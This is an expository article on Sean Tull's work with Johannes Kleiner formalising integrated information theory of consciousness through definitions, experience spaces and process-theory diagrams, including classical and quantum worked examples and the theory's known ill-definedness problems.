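# Sean Tull and the Mathematical Formulation of Theories of Consciousness

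## Who Sean Tull is and what he set out to make exact

Sean Tull is a mathematician who works on category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how things compose, and on the foundations of quantum physics. Between 2018 and 2021, he and Johannes Kleiner, a mathematician and physicist, rewrote integrated information theory (IIT), a leading scientific theory of consciousness, once as a short series of definitions and once as diagrams that cover both quantum and classical systems. They neither proposed a rival theory nor argued that IIT is true.

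Tull took his first degrees in mathematics at Cambridge. From October 2014 to June 2018 he was a doctoral student in Oxford's computer science department under Bob Coecke and Chris Heunen, according to his department page, *Sean Tull*. His thesis was on "operational" theories of physics, which describe what an experimenter can prepare, do and observe, with as few assumptions as possible about what the world is made of. In the same years he worked on a "reconstruction" of quantum theory, an attempt to derive it from a few principles about how physical processes fit together. After three months as a research assistant in Edinburgh, he returned to Oxford in November 2018 on an EPSRC Doctoral Prize, a fellowship from a British research council. Much of the consciousness work dates from that fellowship, which ended in July 2019.

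By June 2021 he had moved to Cambridge Quantum Computing, which merged later that year with Honeywell's quantum business to form Quantinuum. His papers of February and April 2026 still list Quantinuum's London office as his address.

### Integrated information theory in plain words

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed IIT in 2004 and has revised it several times since with his collaborators. IIT starts from experience, whereas most neuroscience of consciousness starts from the brain and looks for activity that accompanies experience. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues describe the method in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, which presents a later version than the one Tull worked on. They first identify the essential properties of experience, then infer what a physical system must be like to support them, and then express the answer mathematically.

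The most important of those properties here is that an experience is a single whole. Nobody sees the left and right halves of a room separately. According to the theory, the physical system behind an experience must therefore also form a whole.

A camera chip may have a million light detectors that together register a great deal, but each one responds only to its own patch of the scene. If the chip were cut in two and both halves kept powered, every detector would work exactly as before. In a brain, what a neuron on one side does next depends partly on what neurons on the other side are doing now, so cutting the connections changes how both halves behave. Integrated information theory (IIT) calls this excess of the whole over its separated parts "integration". It depends on cause and effect inside the system, and has little to do with how clever the system is or how much data passes through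 it.

The core of IIT is an algorithm that takes a description of a physical system in its current state and calculates how much difference separating the parts would make. It produces a number, Φ (capital phi), and a structure built from the system's internal causes and effects. In the theory, Φ represents the intensity of the system's experience, and the structure represents what the experience is like. Stuart (2022), *Quanthoven's Fifth*, quotes Tull as saying, "Most things in the universe have a non-zero phi." He was describing a consequence of IIT, which a sceptic could cite as a reason to reject the theory.

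### The two complaints

Kleiner and Tull worked on version 3.0 of integrated information theory, which dates from 2014. They circulated their first paper on it in February 2020 and published it in a journal in June 2021 as *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory* (Kleiner and Tull, 2021). The paper opens with two complaints.

One problem was the presentation of IIT 3.0, which Tononi's group had set out through worked examples with a running commentary. A reader could follow the calculation for a small network of on-off elements and still not know which steps belonged to the theory and which to the example. This left a mathematician with no clear way to work out what would change if one ingredient changed. *Categorical Theories of Consciousness*, a 2020 grant proposal by Kleiner, Tull and colleagues, called the existing mathematics "rather long-winded".

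The other complaint is that IIT 3.0 applies to too few systems. It covers only those that change in separate time steps, whose next state depends only on the present one, and whose possible states form a discrete set. Adam Barrett and Pedro Mediano, who have criticised the theory's mathematics, had already pointed out these limits. Real neurons do not meet the last condition, because their membrane voltage varies continuously, and the theory does not apply to quantum systems at all. This may not matter much to someone who uses IIT as a rough guide to brain recordings. But Kleiner and Tull argue that if IIT is a fundamental theory of consciousness, it must eventually fit with the rest of physics, which it cannot do while it excludes quantum systems.

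To solve this, they specified only what the algorithm needs in order to run. The result is a general definition of an integrated information theory, which covers both IIT 3.0 and a quantum version. Tull's earlier work on reconstructing quantum theory similarly stripped down a working theory to find which assumptions were essential.

Kleiner and Tull wanted to recover IIT 3.0 exactly, and they state that they neither defend nor attack the structures they found as a description of consciousness. Tull first presented the work at an Oxford conference in September 2019. Barrett had spoken the same day and concluded, according to the programme for the University of Oxford's *Models of Consciousness* (2019), that Φ is not well defined and that the strong form of IIT should be abandoned. In his abstract, which the university also published with a recording as Tull (2019), *Generalised integrated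 information theories*, Tull grants that the theory has "several technical problems" and offers the generalisation as a way to address them.

### Boxes, wires and things thrown away

The second rewriting uses the language of process theories, which comes from Tull's own field. A process theory consists of systems, processes that turn systems into other systems, and two ways of joining processes, one after another or side by side. Mathematicians call the same thing a symmetric monoidal category, and people who work with it mostly draw it as diagrams.

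Processes can be drawn as diagrams that are read from bottom to top, with boxes for the processes and wires for the systems they act on. A box with no wire going in is a state, which is one way of preparing the systems on the wires above it. A symbol like the earth sign in an electrical circuit represents discarding, which means ignoring a system from then on. In a simple example, a state ρ has two wires coming out, A and B. Wire A goes into a box f and comes out as wire C, while wire B ends at the discarding symbol. This diagram represents preparing A and B together, discarding B, and applying f to A.

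Nothing in the drawing fixes what sort of physics it describes. Tull and Kleiner (2020), in *Integrated Information in Process Theories*, fill it in with several. In the classical case a wire is a finite set of possibilities and a box is a table of non-negative numbers f(a, b), which in the ordinary case are the probabilities of getting b from a. To put box g after box f, one sums over everything that might have happened in between:

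(g ∘ f)(a, c) = Σ_b f(a, b) · g(b, c)

Discarding a wire means summing over its possible values. Suppose ρ describes two coins, A and B, that always land alike, both heads half the time and both tails the other half. Discarding B leaves A as a fair coin. The same drawing covers the quantum case, where the wires are Hilbert spaces, the spaces used to describe quantum states, and discarding is an operation called the partial trace. If ρ is a maximally entangled pair of qubits, discarding one leaves the other in the "completely mixed" state, the quantum counterpart of a fair coin.

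In these diagrams, a process is causal, in the technical sense, if running it and then discarding its output is equivalent to discarding its input. For a classical table, this means the probabilities of all the outcomes add up to one. A quantum process is causal if it preserves the trace, which likewise preserves total probability.

The main reason to apply process theories to a theory of consciousness is that they already contain the ideas IIT needs. IIT involves the parts of a system, ignoring a part, replacing an influence with noise, and how the state of one part constrains another. A process theory has a diagram for each of these. Noise, for instance, is the completely mixed state fed into a wire. A process theory can also show a lack of integration, by drawing two independent processes as two boxes side by side with no wire between them. If a system's evolution over time can be redrawn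 in that form, the system splits into two, and IIT is concerned with how far a given system is from splitting this way.

Tull and Kleiner also name as a major motivation the quantum version of IIT that Paolo Zanardi, Michael Tomka and Lorenzo Campos Venuti published in 2018, which adapted the classical version. Expressing both in one language means that nobody has to adapt IIT by hand again for the next kind of physics.

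The group also hoped to learn something about physics, although none of this work implies that brains exploit quantum effects. In its 2020 proposal, the group wrote of addressing the role of fundamental physics in consciousness, and in 2022 Tull called the relation between IIT's version of consciousness and quantum collapse "another ongoing question".

### The circle around the work

The two IIT papers are joint work throughout. According to the 2021 article's statement of contributions, Kleiner and Tull conceived the project and wrote the article together, so there is no sensible way to divide its ideas between them. Kleiner also has his own research programme on what mathematical form a theory of consciousness should take, which is easy to credit to Tull by mistake.

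Coecke, Tull's doctoral supervisor, pioneered diagrammatic reasoning in quantum information and later became chief scientist at Quantinuum. Quanlong Wang, from the same Oxford group, used a related graphical language to model ideas from Yogacara, a Buddhist school that holds that only mind exists. Robin Lorenz was an Oxford doctoral student in 2019 and is now Tull's colleague and frequent co-author. Tull, Wang, Kleiner and Coecke won a grant of more than $100,000 from the Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi) to extend the method to other theories of consciousness. FQXi's page for the grant, *Categorical Theories of Consciousness*, lists Tull as the awardee. Stuart asked Holly Andersen, a philosopher at Simon Fraser University, for an outside opinion. She liked the direction but thought the group would move faster if it let more features of consciousness itself constrain the mathematics.

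The circle put much of its effort into building a field. Kleiner led the team, which included Lorenz, that organised the 2019 Oxford conference. The four-day event drew close to 100 people. Roger Penrose was an invited speaker, and Tull gave a talk. Kleiner and Lorenz had already run an online seminar through 2018, and Tull joined them in organising its successor, Mathematical Consciousness Science. Kleiner and colleagues report that by 2020 it had more than 600 registered participants and live audiences of over 150.

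A formal body, the Association for Mathematical Consciousness Science (AMCS), followed. Its constitution is dated 8 January 2021, and The Quantum Record's *Science Probes the Frontiers of Quantum and Mathematical Consciousness* credits the mathematician Lenore Blum with founding it that year. Tull listed the association among his affiliations in August 2023, on Tull, Kleiner and St Clere Smithe (2023), *Active Inference in String Diagrams*. He was not among the officers it named that spring, who were Blum (president), Kleiner (chair of the board), Jonathan Mason (vice chair) and Lorenz (treasurer).

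That list of officers comes from an open letter the association published in April 2023, *The Responsible Development of AI Agenda Needs to Include Consciousness Research*. The letter called for faster research into consciousness to find out whether AI systems are or could become conscious, and took no position on whether AI development should pause. Tull signed it, along with well over a hundred others. His signature doesn't show whether he thinks an AI system could be conscious, and he has made no known statement on the question.

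A month later he was one of five editors who introduced a collection of journal articles. In their editorial, *Mathematical and empirical foundations of models of consciousness* (Arsiwalla, Kleiner, Tull and colleagues, 2023), they write that the field has plenty of data and models but lacks a common framework connecting the mathematical work to the empirical, as theoretical physics does for physics. The collection ranges from a simulated cortex of about ten billion nodes to an opinion piece on information theory, and it includes Kleiner and Tull's own IIT paper. The editorial's summary of that paper follows its abstract almost word for word, so it is not an independent endorsement.

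### What he has worked on since

Most of Tull's later papers apply the same diagrams to concepts, causal models, and theories of how brains predict their surroundings. His AI work concerns models whose structure a person can interpret. In a 2024 paper with Lorenz, Coecke and others, he treats a model as a diagram plus an assignment of concrete functions to its boxes, and asks whether the boxes and wires mean anything to a human reader. They do in decision trees and sparse linear models, but not in transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT. Quantinuum (2024) quotes him describing interpretable models as "serving instead as their own explanation". *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) takes up the definition and adds measures of how faithful and how simple an explanation is. Tull has since moved on to asking when a simple causal model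 is a true summary of a complicated one. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) requires that translating an input into the simple model's terms and then answering a question there give the same result as answering it in the complicated model and then translating the answer.

His most recent paper, on human judgement, weakens an argument for modelling the mind with quantum mathematics. Psychologists have found that the order in which people face two questions can change how likely they are to give each answer. Ordinary Bayesian models cannot reproduce this, because in them answering a question does not change the underlying mental state. Quantum measurements do change the state, so some researchers have argued for using quantum mathematics to model judgement, without making any claim about quantum physics in the brain. In *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*,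 Tull and Ozawa (2026) represented a decision as a box in a diagram that takes in a mental state and puts out an answer and an updated state, leaving open which physics describes the box. They proved that if classical models may also update the state, at least one of them fits essentially any data from decisions made one after another. They argue that strictly ruling out classical models would require decisions made in parallel whose joint statistics violate a Bell inequality, a test physicists use to show that no classical account of separated particles works.

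## Describing an experience by its mathematical structure

Kleiner and Tull treat integrated information theory as a map from physical systems to experiences. *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory* gives the map in two parts. One part assigns each system S a space E(S) of every experience S could have. The other assigns each state s of S a point in that space, E(S, s), which is the experience S has in that state.

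A human brain would have an enormous space of possible experiences, and its state at this moment would pick out one point in that space. An octopus would have a different space. A complete theory of this form would therefore describe everything an octopus could experience, as well as what it is experiencing now.

Few theories of consciousness describe the mathematical structure of an experience. Kleiner (2024), in *Mathematical Approaches in the Scientific Study of Consciousness*, puts the number of published scientific theories at 39 or more, most of which use no mathematics. Many deal only with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person consciously saw a flash. Kleiner thinks a space of experiences represents the subject of such theories more faithfully, but he also warns that too much exactness can hold back a research programme.

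### What counts as an experience space

An experience space is a set E whose members stand for experiences. Each experience e has an intensity ‖e‖, which is zero or a positive number. Any two experiences e and e′ have a distance d(e, e′), again zero or positive. And for every number r that is zero or more, there is a rescaled experience r·e, subject to these rules:

‖r·e‖ = r‖e‖, r·(s·e) = (rs)·e, 1·e = e

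Doubling an experience doubles its intensity, and doubling it and then tripling the result multiplies it by six. Rescaling lets Kleiner and Tull separate how strong an experience is from what it is like. The intensity of E(S, s) is Φ, and rescaling the experience to intensity 1 gives what they call its quality.

This definition of an experience space doesn't include colours, sounds, a subject or the passage of time, because the IIT algorithm doesn't use them. Things unrelated to experience can satisfy it. For example, the possible lengths of a rope form an experience space if intensity is length, distance is the difference between two lengths, and rescaling is stretching.

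Even the word "distance" promises more than the definition requires. Mathematicians call a distance function a metric if it is zero only between a thing and itself, is the same in both directions, and never makes a detour shorter than the direct route. An experience space need not meet any of these conditions, and the distance in IIT 3.0 breaks all of them. That version builds experiences from components, each of which is a pair (x, r) with a quality x and an intensity r. The distance between two components is

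d((x, r), (y, s)) = r · d(x, y)

Only the starting point's intensity affects the distance. Suppose the qualities x and y are 2 apart. Going from x at intensity 1 to y at intensity 3 gives a distance of 2, but going back gives 6. Going from x at intensity 1 to x at intensity 3 gives zero, since the quality has not changed. A route from any x to any y that passes through x at intensity zero has a total distance of zero.

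### Why distance should follow similarity

Barrett and Mediano had complained that IIT's choice of metrics is partly arbitrary. The classical theory compares probability distributions by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another by shifting probability. The quantum version uses the trace distance, which measures how well an experimenter could tell two quantum states apart. A different metric can change both the calculated amount of consciousness and what the experience is supposed to be like.

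Kleiner and Tull say in *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory* that justifying a metric is more a philosophical task than a technical one. Their suggested justification is that every point in the space stands for an experience, so the distance between two points should reflect how similar the subject finds the two experiences.

Their suggestion relies on a more general argument. Experiences are related to one another; for example, orange looks more like red than like blue. Mathematics can express such relations, for instance as distances or as an ordering. So, according to the structural view, a theory that describes experience mathematically should use structures whose relations match the experienced ones. Tull co-wrote the passage about distances, but most of the philosophical defence is Kleiner's.

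The view is easiest to apply to colour, where researchers already have formulas for how different two colours look. It is much harder to apply to IIT's comparisons between a system and the same system after a cut, since no subject has had both experiences and can say how alike they were. The existing distance also measures similarity poorly. If someone saw the same room once while drowsy and once while alert, and the two experiences differed only in Φ, the distance between them would be zero, though they would hardly seem the same to that person.

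Kleiner and Tull close by saying that the correspondence between experience spaces and lived experience still needs to be properly understood, both for their general definition and for the particular spaces in classical and quantum IIT. They single out qualia, the felt qualities of experience, which philosophers often describe as ineffable.

### Four hues on a circle

A small example shows why qualia are a problem. Suppose red, yellow, green and blue are arranged in that order around a circle, with neighbours at distance 1 and opposites at distance 2. Red is then 1 from yellow and blue, and 2 from green.

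If every name moves one place round, so that "yellow" goes where "red" was, "green" where "yellow" was, and so on, every distance stays the same. Someone who knew only the distances could therefore not tell which point is red. There are eight ways to assign the names without changing any distance: four rotations, including the one that moves nothing, and four mirror images.

Kleiner turned this sort of ambiguity into a condition on theories in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* (2019). If the quality of red is private or ineffable, nobody can show anyone else which quality they mean by "red", but people can still agree that orange is more like red than like blue. The names of the qualities are then conventions, and any renaming that preserves the relations is equally valid. If a theory's laws held under one naming but failed under another, the theory would depend on a fact that nobody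 could communicate. The laws must therefore hold under all of these namings, which makes the renamings a symmetry of the theory. Physicists similarly hold that a law of motion shouldn't depend on where someone puts the origin of the coordinates.

The argument shows what follows for a theory if qualities are ineffable, but not that they are. How much follows depends on how regular the space is, and real colours are less regular than the circle. A vivid yellow is lighter than a vivid blue, so adding lightness to the description rules out swapping them. If red and green are equally light, only two of the eight namings remain, the original and the one that swaps red with green. A structuralist can hope that enough relations would leave only one naming, so that each quality could be identified from its place among the others.

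### When a structure belongs to experience

The rope shows that a space can satisfy a definition without having anything to do with experience. Kleiner later worked on this problem with Tim Ludwig, a theoretical physicist at Utrecht University. In *What is a mathematical structure of conscious experience?* (2024), they found that earlier proposals relied, openly or not, on two conditions. The elements of the structure had to correspond to aspects of experience, such as colours, and the structure had to satisfy its axioms.

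These conditions admit too many structures. A mathematician can give any set of colours a discrete topology, in which every subset counts as part of the structure, or can split the colours into two groups and recognise only those groups, the whole set and the empty set. The two structures are incompatible, yet both meet the conditions, so experience would have to be both discrete and not discrete. Similarly, if one distance function meets the conditions, so does the same function multiplied by any positive number. Kleiner and Ludwig also call it a "red flag" that a few lines of mathematics, with almost no facts about experience, can apparently establish what structure experience has.

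Their own definition requires something in the experience that corresponds to each relation. It uses the idea of a variation, which is any change from one experience to another, whether an experimenter brings it about or the subject imagines it. A mathematical structure is a structure of conscious experience if and only if:

- its elements are aspects of experience, and
- for each of its relations or functions, there is an aspect of experience that a variation changes exactly when the variation fails to preserve that relation or function.

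Kleiner and Ludwig test the definition on three colour chips. One chip is a fixed reference, and the subject sees the left chip as less similar to the reference than the right chip is. The experience contains both the colours and this noticed difference. If an experimenter swaps the left and right chips, the ordering no longer holds from left to right, and the subject no longer experiences the left chip as the less similar one. If the experimenter replaces both chips with new colours that keep the ordering, the noticed difference remains. Because the noticed difference is present when the ordering holds and absent when it doesn't, the ordering qualifies as a structure of experience. The example assumes that the ordering is transitive, meaning that if one colour is less similar to the reference than a second, and the second less than a third, then the first is less similar than the third.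 Kleiner and Ludwig say that only experiments can settle whether this always holds.

Distances may not pass the same test. The preprint of Kleiner and Ludwig's *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?* (2023) argues against them in a section that is absent from the published version. People experience one pair of colours as more alike than another pair, but they don't experience two colours as a particular number of degrees apart. The preprint also points out that mathematicians have to construct the real numbers by an elaborate procedure, and that nothing in experience seems to correspond to that procedure.

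If that is right, it counts against the experience space that Kleiner had defined with Tull, in which distances and intensities are both real numbers. The space might still be useful for calculation, but the answer to the charge of arbitrariness would be weaker, because experienced similarity would rule out some metrics without selecting one. Many different distance functions fit the same ordering by similarity, and they can give different values of Φ. For example, doubling every distance preserves the ordering but doubles φ.

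### Newman's objection

The most damaging objection to the structural view dates from 1928, when the mathematician Max Newman raised it against Bertrand Russell's account of what we can know about the physical world. Newman argued that any collection of things can have any structure, provided it has enough members, because a relation in the mathematical sense is only a list of which things go with which. For example, we can stipulate that one smell is at distance 1 from a second, 2 from a third and 1 from a fourth, and continue in the same way for the others. The four smells then have exactly the structure of the four hues. So if we say only that some relation arranges the smells in a circle, we have said no more than that there are four of them.

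Kleiner, in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, argues that this threatens IIT directly because the theory doesn't specify which experienced relations its mathematical structure represents. With a human subject, a theorist can identify a relation by pointing to an example, such as the similarity the subject notices between two shades. That doesn't work for an animal without language, or for a language model, which in Kleiner's view does not use language as we do. If IIT claims only that some suitable relation exists for such a system, the claim has no content beyond the number of elements. The philosopher David Chalmers has raised the related difficulty of how to translate the theory's mathematics into the terms of experience, which he calls IIT's Rosetta Stone problem.

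Kleiner replies with the definition he developed with Ludwig. It requires that, for each relation, the experience contain a "higher-order" property, meaning a property that connects other properties, such as the noticed similarity of two shades. This property must persist when the relation persists and disappear when the relation does. Kleiner argues that weaker requirements fail. If the experience only had to contain some higher-order property, that property might have nothing to do with the relation. Requiring it to connect the same number of things as the relation does would not be enough either, because very different relations connect things in pairs. Under the full definition, writing down distances for four smells is not enough, because someone smelling them would also have to notice something that persisted and disappeared along with those distances.

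Chalmers prefers a different reply, that only natural relations count, not made-up ones. Kleiner objects that scientists may change their minds about which relations are natural, and that picking them out may require the non-structural language the theorist was trying to avoid. He also doubts that experience itself comes with mathematical relations, natural or otherwise.

Kleiner's reply answers Newman's point that structure is too easy to come by, but he sees a limit to it. His criterion identifies a relation by the changes that preserve it, so it cannot distinguish between relations that have no symmetries, meaning that no rearrangement of their elements preserves them. Kleiner's main answer is that such a relation could not have a matching property in experience anyway, so the criterion misses nothing. This is hard to reconcile with the colour chips. If five shades are ranked by their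 similarity to a reference, with no ties, the ranking is preserved only when every shade stays where it is. Yet Kleiner and Ludwig prove that such an ordering is a structure of experience. Their proof works because it requires a change to preserve only the order of the two shades in view, which is a much weaker condition than preserving the whole ranking. So Kleiner's answer fails for at least some relations without symmetries, and he may need the other option he mentions, which is to improve the criterion.

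None of this determines which hue is red. Even if the similarities a subject notices matched the circle perfectly, rotating the names around it would leave every distance unchanged. The philosophers William Seager and Godehard Brüntrup take Newman's problem to show that consciousness must have intrinsic qualities, which no description of relations captures.

Kleiner sets out two ways a structuralist can respond. The bolder response is that experience has no features beyond its structure, so once all the relations are fixed, there is no further fact about which point is red. The more cautious response is that there may be such a fact, but nobody could know it. The bolder response is hard to accept for anyone who thinks that two people could agree on every comparison between colours and still see them differently. The cautious one avoids that difficulty, but it means accepting that a theory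 of structure may leave something out.

### Starting from the relations

Other researchers have applied category theory to the structure of experience in a different way. In 2022, for example, Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Steven Phillips and Hayato Saigo modelled that structure as an "enriched" category based on similarity judgements, in which the link between two experiences can be a graded value.

In *Categorical AI phenomenology* (2026), Robert Prentner uses relations between experiences that need not be similarities. He starts with a set X of possible experiential states and a function Q that assigns a value to each pair of them. In his main examples, the value is 1 if one state follows the other and 0 if it does not. With two states, "off" and "on", there are four possible rules for which state comes next: stay put, switch, always go to "off", or always go to "on". An agent's actions can determine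 which rule applies, and Prentner builds a category out of the rules and the ways they combine.

Kleiner and Tull begin with a physical system and calculate a point in its experience space, including an intensity. Prentner instead begins with the relations between possible experiences, and his account has no counterpart to Φ. He aims to cover artificial systems as well as living ones, and treats whether a computer is conscious as a question of how far it exhibits certain relational structures.

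Newman's objection has less force against Prentner's examples, because whether one state of a machine follows another is a fact about the machine, not a list someone has drawn up. But his formalism gives no reason to think the states are experiences. Prentner considers a robot whose single memory state switches between "off" and "on", and asks whether it would be minimally conscious. He says this is hard to answer because the robot has almost no interesting structure.

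## Integrated information theory rewritten as definitions and diagrams

In *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory*, Kleiner and Tull separate the parts of IIT that can vary from a procedure that stays fixed. Each version of the theory specifies which systems it covers, how to cut them, and how to calculate the influence of one part on another. The same few steps then assign an experience and its intensity, Φ, to any system in any state.

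A system of two elements, A and B, is enough to illustrate the steps. Each element is either on or off, and both are on now. At every time step, each takes on the other's present state with 90% reliability.

### Systems, cuts and repertoires

A system needs a set of states, a list of subsystems and a list of ways to divide it. In IIT 3.0, a system is a collection of elements with a table that gives the probability of each next state given the present state. Its subsystems are smaller collections of these elements, with everything outside them held in its present state.

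Each way of dividing a system produces a cut system with the same elements but with noise in place of some causal links. If a cut replaces the link from A to B with noise, for example, B comes on half the time whatever A does.

The influence of one part on another involves two subsystems, called the mechanism and the purview, which may overlap. The mechanism's present state constrains the purview's past or future. The effect repertoire gives the probabilities of the purview's next states when the mechanism is in its present state and everything else is noise. The cause repertoire does the same for the purview's previous states. With A as mechanism and B as purview, the effect repertoire is (0.1, 0.9), so B will be off with probability 0.1 and on with probability 0.9.

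### From φ to Φ

The procedure next measures how much of a repertoire survives when the mechanism and purview are split into two groups that can't influence each other. The integration φ of a repertoire e is the distance to the closest split version:

φ(e) = min d(e, e_z), over all splits z except the trivial one

The only real way to split A from B leaves B with pure noise, (0.5, 0.5). Turning (0.1, 0.9) into (0.5, 0.5) means moving 0.4 of the probability from one state to the other, so φ = 0.4.

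The trivial split puts A and B in one group and leaves the other empty. This changes nothing, whichever group is listed first, so if either order counted as a cut, every φ would be zero. Tull and Kleiner's formula, as written, excludes only one order, so the reader has to exclude the other as well. *Towards Quantum Integrated Information Theory* (Zanardi, Tomka and Venuti, 2018) avoids the problem by ignoring the order of the groups.

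The pair AB can also be both the mechanism and the purview. Both elements will be on at the next step with probability 0.81. One possible split groups A's present state with B's next state, and B's present state with A's next state. Because the two elements copy each other independently, this split predicts 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and also gives the right probabilities for the other three outcomes. The distance is zero, so φ = 0.

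For each mechanism, the procedure finds the core effect, which is the purview with the highest φ for effects, and the core cause, which is the purview with the highest φ for causes. A has no influence on its own next state, and its influence on the pair AB splits without loss, so its core effect is B. Its core cause is also B, because A's present state came from B. A mechanism's φ is the smaller of its cause and effect values, which are both 0.4 for A.

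The two core repertoires, rescaled to that φ, make up the mechanism's "concept". Kleiner and Tull call a system's full collection of concepts its Q-shape. In this example, the Q-shape contains a concept for A and a concept for B, each with intensity 0.4, and a concept for the pair with intensity zero.

The procedure then makes the same kind of comparison for the whole system. For each cut, it recalculates all the concepts and adds up how far they have moved, then keeps the cut that makes the least difference. Cutting the link from A to B removes A's effect and B's cause. Each of those repertoires moves by 0.4. Multiplying this by the concept's intensity, also 0.4, gives 0.16 for each and 0.32 in total. Cutting the other link gives the same result.

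Finally, the procedure does this for every subsystem and picks the one with the highest value, the "major complex". According to IIT, this is the conscious part of the system. Here it is the pair, and the experience is its Q-shape rescaled to intensity Φ = 0.32.

That figure for Φ would double to 0.64 if Kleiner and Tull included a step described in the supplement to the paper on PyPhi, the standard software for IIT. When a cut brings a concept's φ to zero, the whole concept counts as lost, including whichever of its cause and effect survived the cut. Kleiner and Tull report that none of the other papers they consulted describes this step, and that a small addition to their definitions could include it. Its omission weakens their claim to recover IIT 3.0 exactly. If the copying is perfectly reliable, their definitions as written give Φ = 0.5, while Hanson and Walker (2023), in *On the non-uniqueness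 problem in integrated information theory*, list a published value of 1.

### The same steps as diagrams

In Tull and Kleiner's diagrams, the system's evolution over one time step is a box T. To get an effect repertoire, one puts the mechanism's present state on its own wires and noise on all the others, runs T, and discards every output except the purview:

effect of M on P = (discard everything but P) ∘ T ∘ (state of M, noise elsewhere)

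For the copying pair, this means feeding "on" into A's wire and noise into B's, then discarding A's output. This leaves B's output, (0.1, 0.9).

The cause repertoire uses the same diagram with T reversed. In the classical case, reversing a process swaps the rows and columns of its probability table. The results may not add up to one, so Tull and Kleiner rescale them. This gives the probability of each previous state, given the present one, if all previous states were equally likely beforehand.

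Cuts are also simple to draw. A symmetric cut replaces T with two boxes side by side, one for each half of the system. Each box runs T with noise in place of the other half's input and discards the other half's output.

The same instructions work for quantum processes, where the reversed process is T's adjoint, a standard operation in quantum theory. Tull and Kleiner say the result is "precisely" the quantum integrated information theory of Zanardi and colleagues.

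The two versions agree on φ. In Zanardi and colleagues' first example, two qubits swap states, which is the quantum counterpart of perfect copying. Each qubit has φ = 1/2 and the pair has φ = 0. For the whole system, Zanardi and colleagues get Φ = 1/2, while Tull and Kleiner's definitions give Φ = 1. The results differ only in scale, because Tull and Kleiner add the changes to causes and effects instead of averaging them.

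Some quantum results have no classical counterpart. For example, Zanardi and colleagues find Φ = 3/4 for two maximally entangled qubits that don't interact or change. They stress that they are not trying to explain consciousness by quantum effects, and that other quantum versions of IIT are possible.

### Why the classical diagrams give only a toy model

Using classical processes in the same diagrams produces what Tull and Kleiner call a toy model of IIT 3.0, because IIT 3.0 itself cuts systems and builds repertoires differently.

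Cuts in IIT 3.0 are directional, replacing the influence of one half on the other with noise but leaving the reverse influence alone. In a chain where A drives B and B drives C, with no feedback, a directional cut can remove all links from C to A and B. No such links exist, so the cut changes nothing and Φ is zero. Albantakis and colleagues accept the general consequence that a purely feed-forward system cannot be conscious. With symmetric cuts, however, every division of the chain breaks a link that B's concept depends on, so Φ is above zero. The toy model and the quantum version both use symmetric cuts, so both lose one of IIT's best-known claims.

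IIT 3.0 also builds its repertoires one element at a time. Suppose A feeds both B and C, and noise replaces A. In the plain diagram, one random value reaches both, so B and C are either both on or both off. IIT 3.0 sends separate noise to each, which makes all four combinations equally likely. To draw this, Tull and Kleiner need a box that copies a state onto several wires. Classical theories have such a box, but quantum theory doesn't, because the no-cloning theorem rules out a process that copies every quantum state. They therefore can't simply carry the full IIT 3.0 over to quantum systems.

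### Continuous time and unbounded states

Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, objected that a quantity meant to be as fundamental as mass or charge must have a definite value for every physical system. IIT 3.0 requires all past states to be equally likely at the outset, which is impossible when their range is unbounded. It also assumes that the next state depends only on the present one, which is false for brain recordings and for currents through a cell's membrane.

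Their example is a random walk that moves up or down by one at each step. Suppose an observer records only whether the walk is above some threshold. The chance that it will still be above the threshold after the next step depends on its current height. The observer doesn't know this height, and can't treat all possible heights as equally likely because there are infinitely many. This is a problem because IIT requires maximizing Φ over every level of detail at which one could describe the system, including this one.

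Kleiner and Tull respond by changing the repertoires and leaving the rest of the procedure almost unchanged. They use the system's whole trajectory instead of a table for one time step. They fix the mechanism's state at time zero, average over the possible states of everything else, and look at the purview at a later or earlier time. For continuous time they have to choose which time to look at, and they find the limit far into the future or the past most reasonable.

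This choice is awkward because any system whose state eventually stops depending on its starting state would lose all its effects. In a continuous-time version of the noisy copying pair, for example, A's influence on B would gradually fade to nothing in the limit, and φ would be zero.

For unbounded states, Kleiner and Tull replace the missing uniform distribution with a uniform measure, such as ordinary length on a line, and average over a "sufficiently large" region of finite size. They don't say which region, and the choice could matter. In the random walk, averaging over the ten heights just above the threshold gives a probability of 0.95 that the walk stays above it, while averaging over a thousand heights gives 0.9995.

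Their approach also assumes that a system's present state determines its trajectory, at least probabilistically. The description available to Barrett and Mediano's observer doesn't meet this assumption. Kleiner and Tull do not think their particular definitions are "satisfying as a general definition of IIT", but offer them as evidence that one can change the repertoires without rebuilding the theory. IIT 4.0, published in 2023, still uses discrete time steps and a finite set of states, and Albantakis and colleagues list conflict with physics among the ways the theory could turn out to be wrong.

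### When the core is not unique

The procedure repeatedly selects the purview or subsystem with the highest φ. Kleiner and Tull's definition covers the case where no maximum exists, but not ties for the highest φ.

Such a tie arises, for example, when A is on and both B and C copy it perfectly. A changes B's probabilities from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1), so its effect on B has φ = 0.5. The same is true of C. When the purview is B and C together, the least damaging split keeps A's influence on one of them and replaces its influence on the other with noise, which again gives φ = 0.5. B, C and BC are therefore tied, and the definition does not determine which is A's core effect.

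The choice of core effect changes the distances used to calculate Φ. Suppose a cut then removes the link from A to B, leaving C as the only possible core effect. A's effect repertoire moves by 0 if the original core was C, by 0.5 if it was BC, and by 1 if it was B.

Tull and Kleiner conclude that the algorithm "is not even well-defined". Others had noticed this before them, and Hanson and Walker trace the observation back to 2012. Krohn and Ostwald's *Computing Integrated Information* (2016) also reports the problem, and Moon (2019), in *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia*, blames IIT's exclusion postulate, which requires each mechanism to have one definite cause and effect. The rewriting makes the source of the problem easier to see because it uses a single definition of a core for both mechanisms and whole systems.

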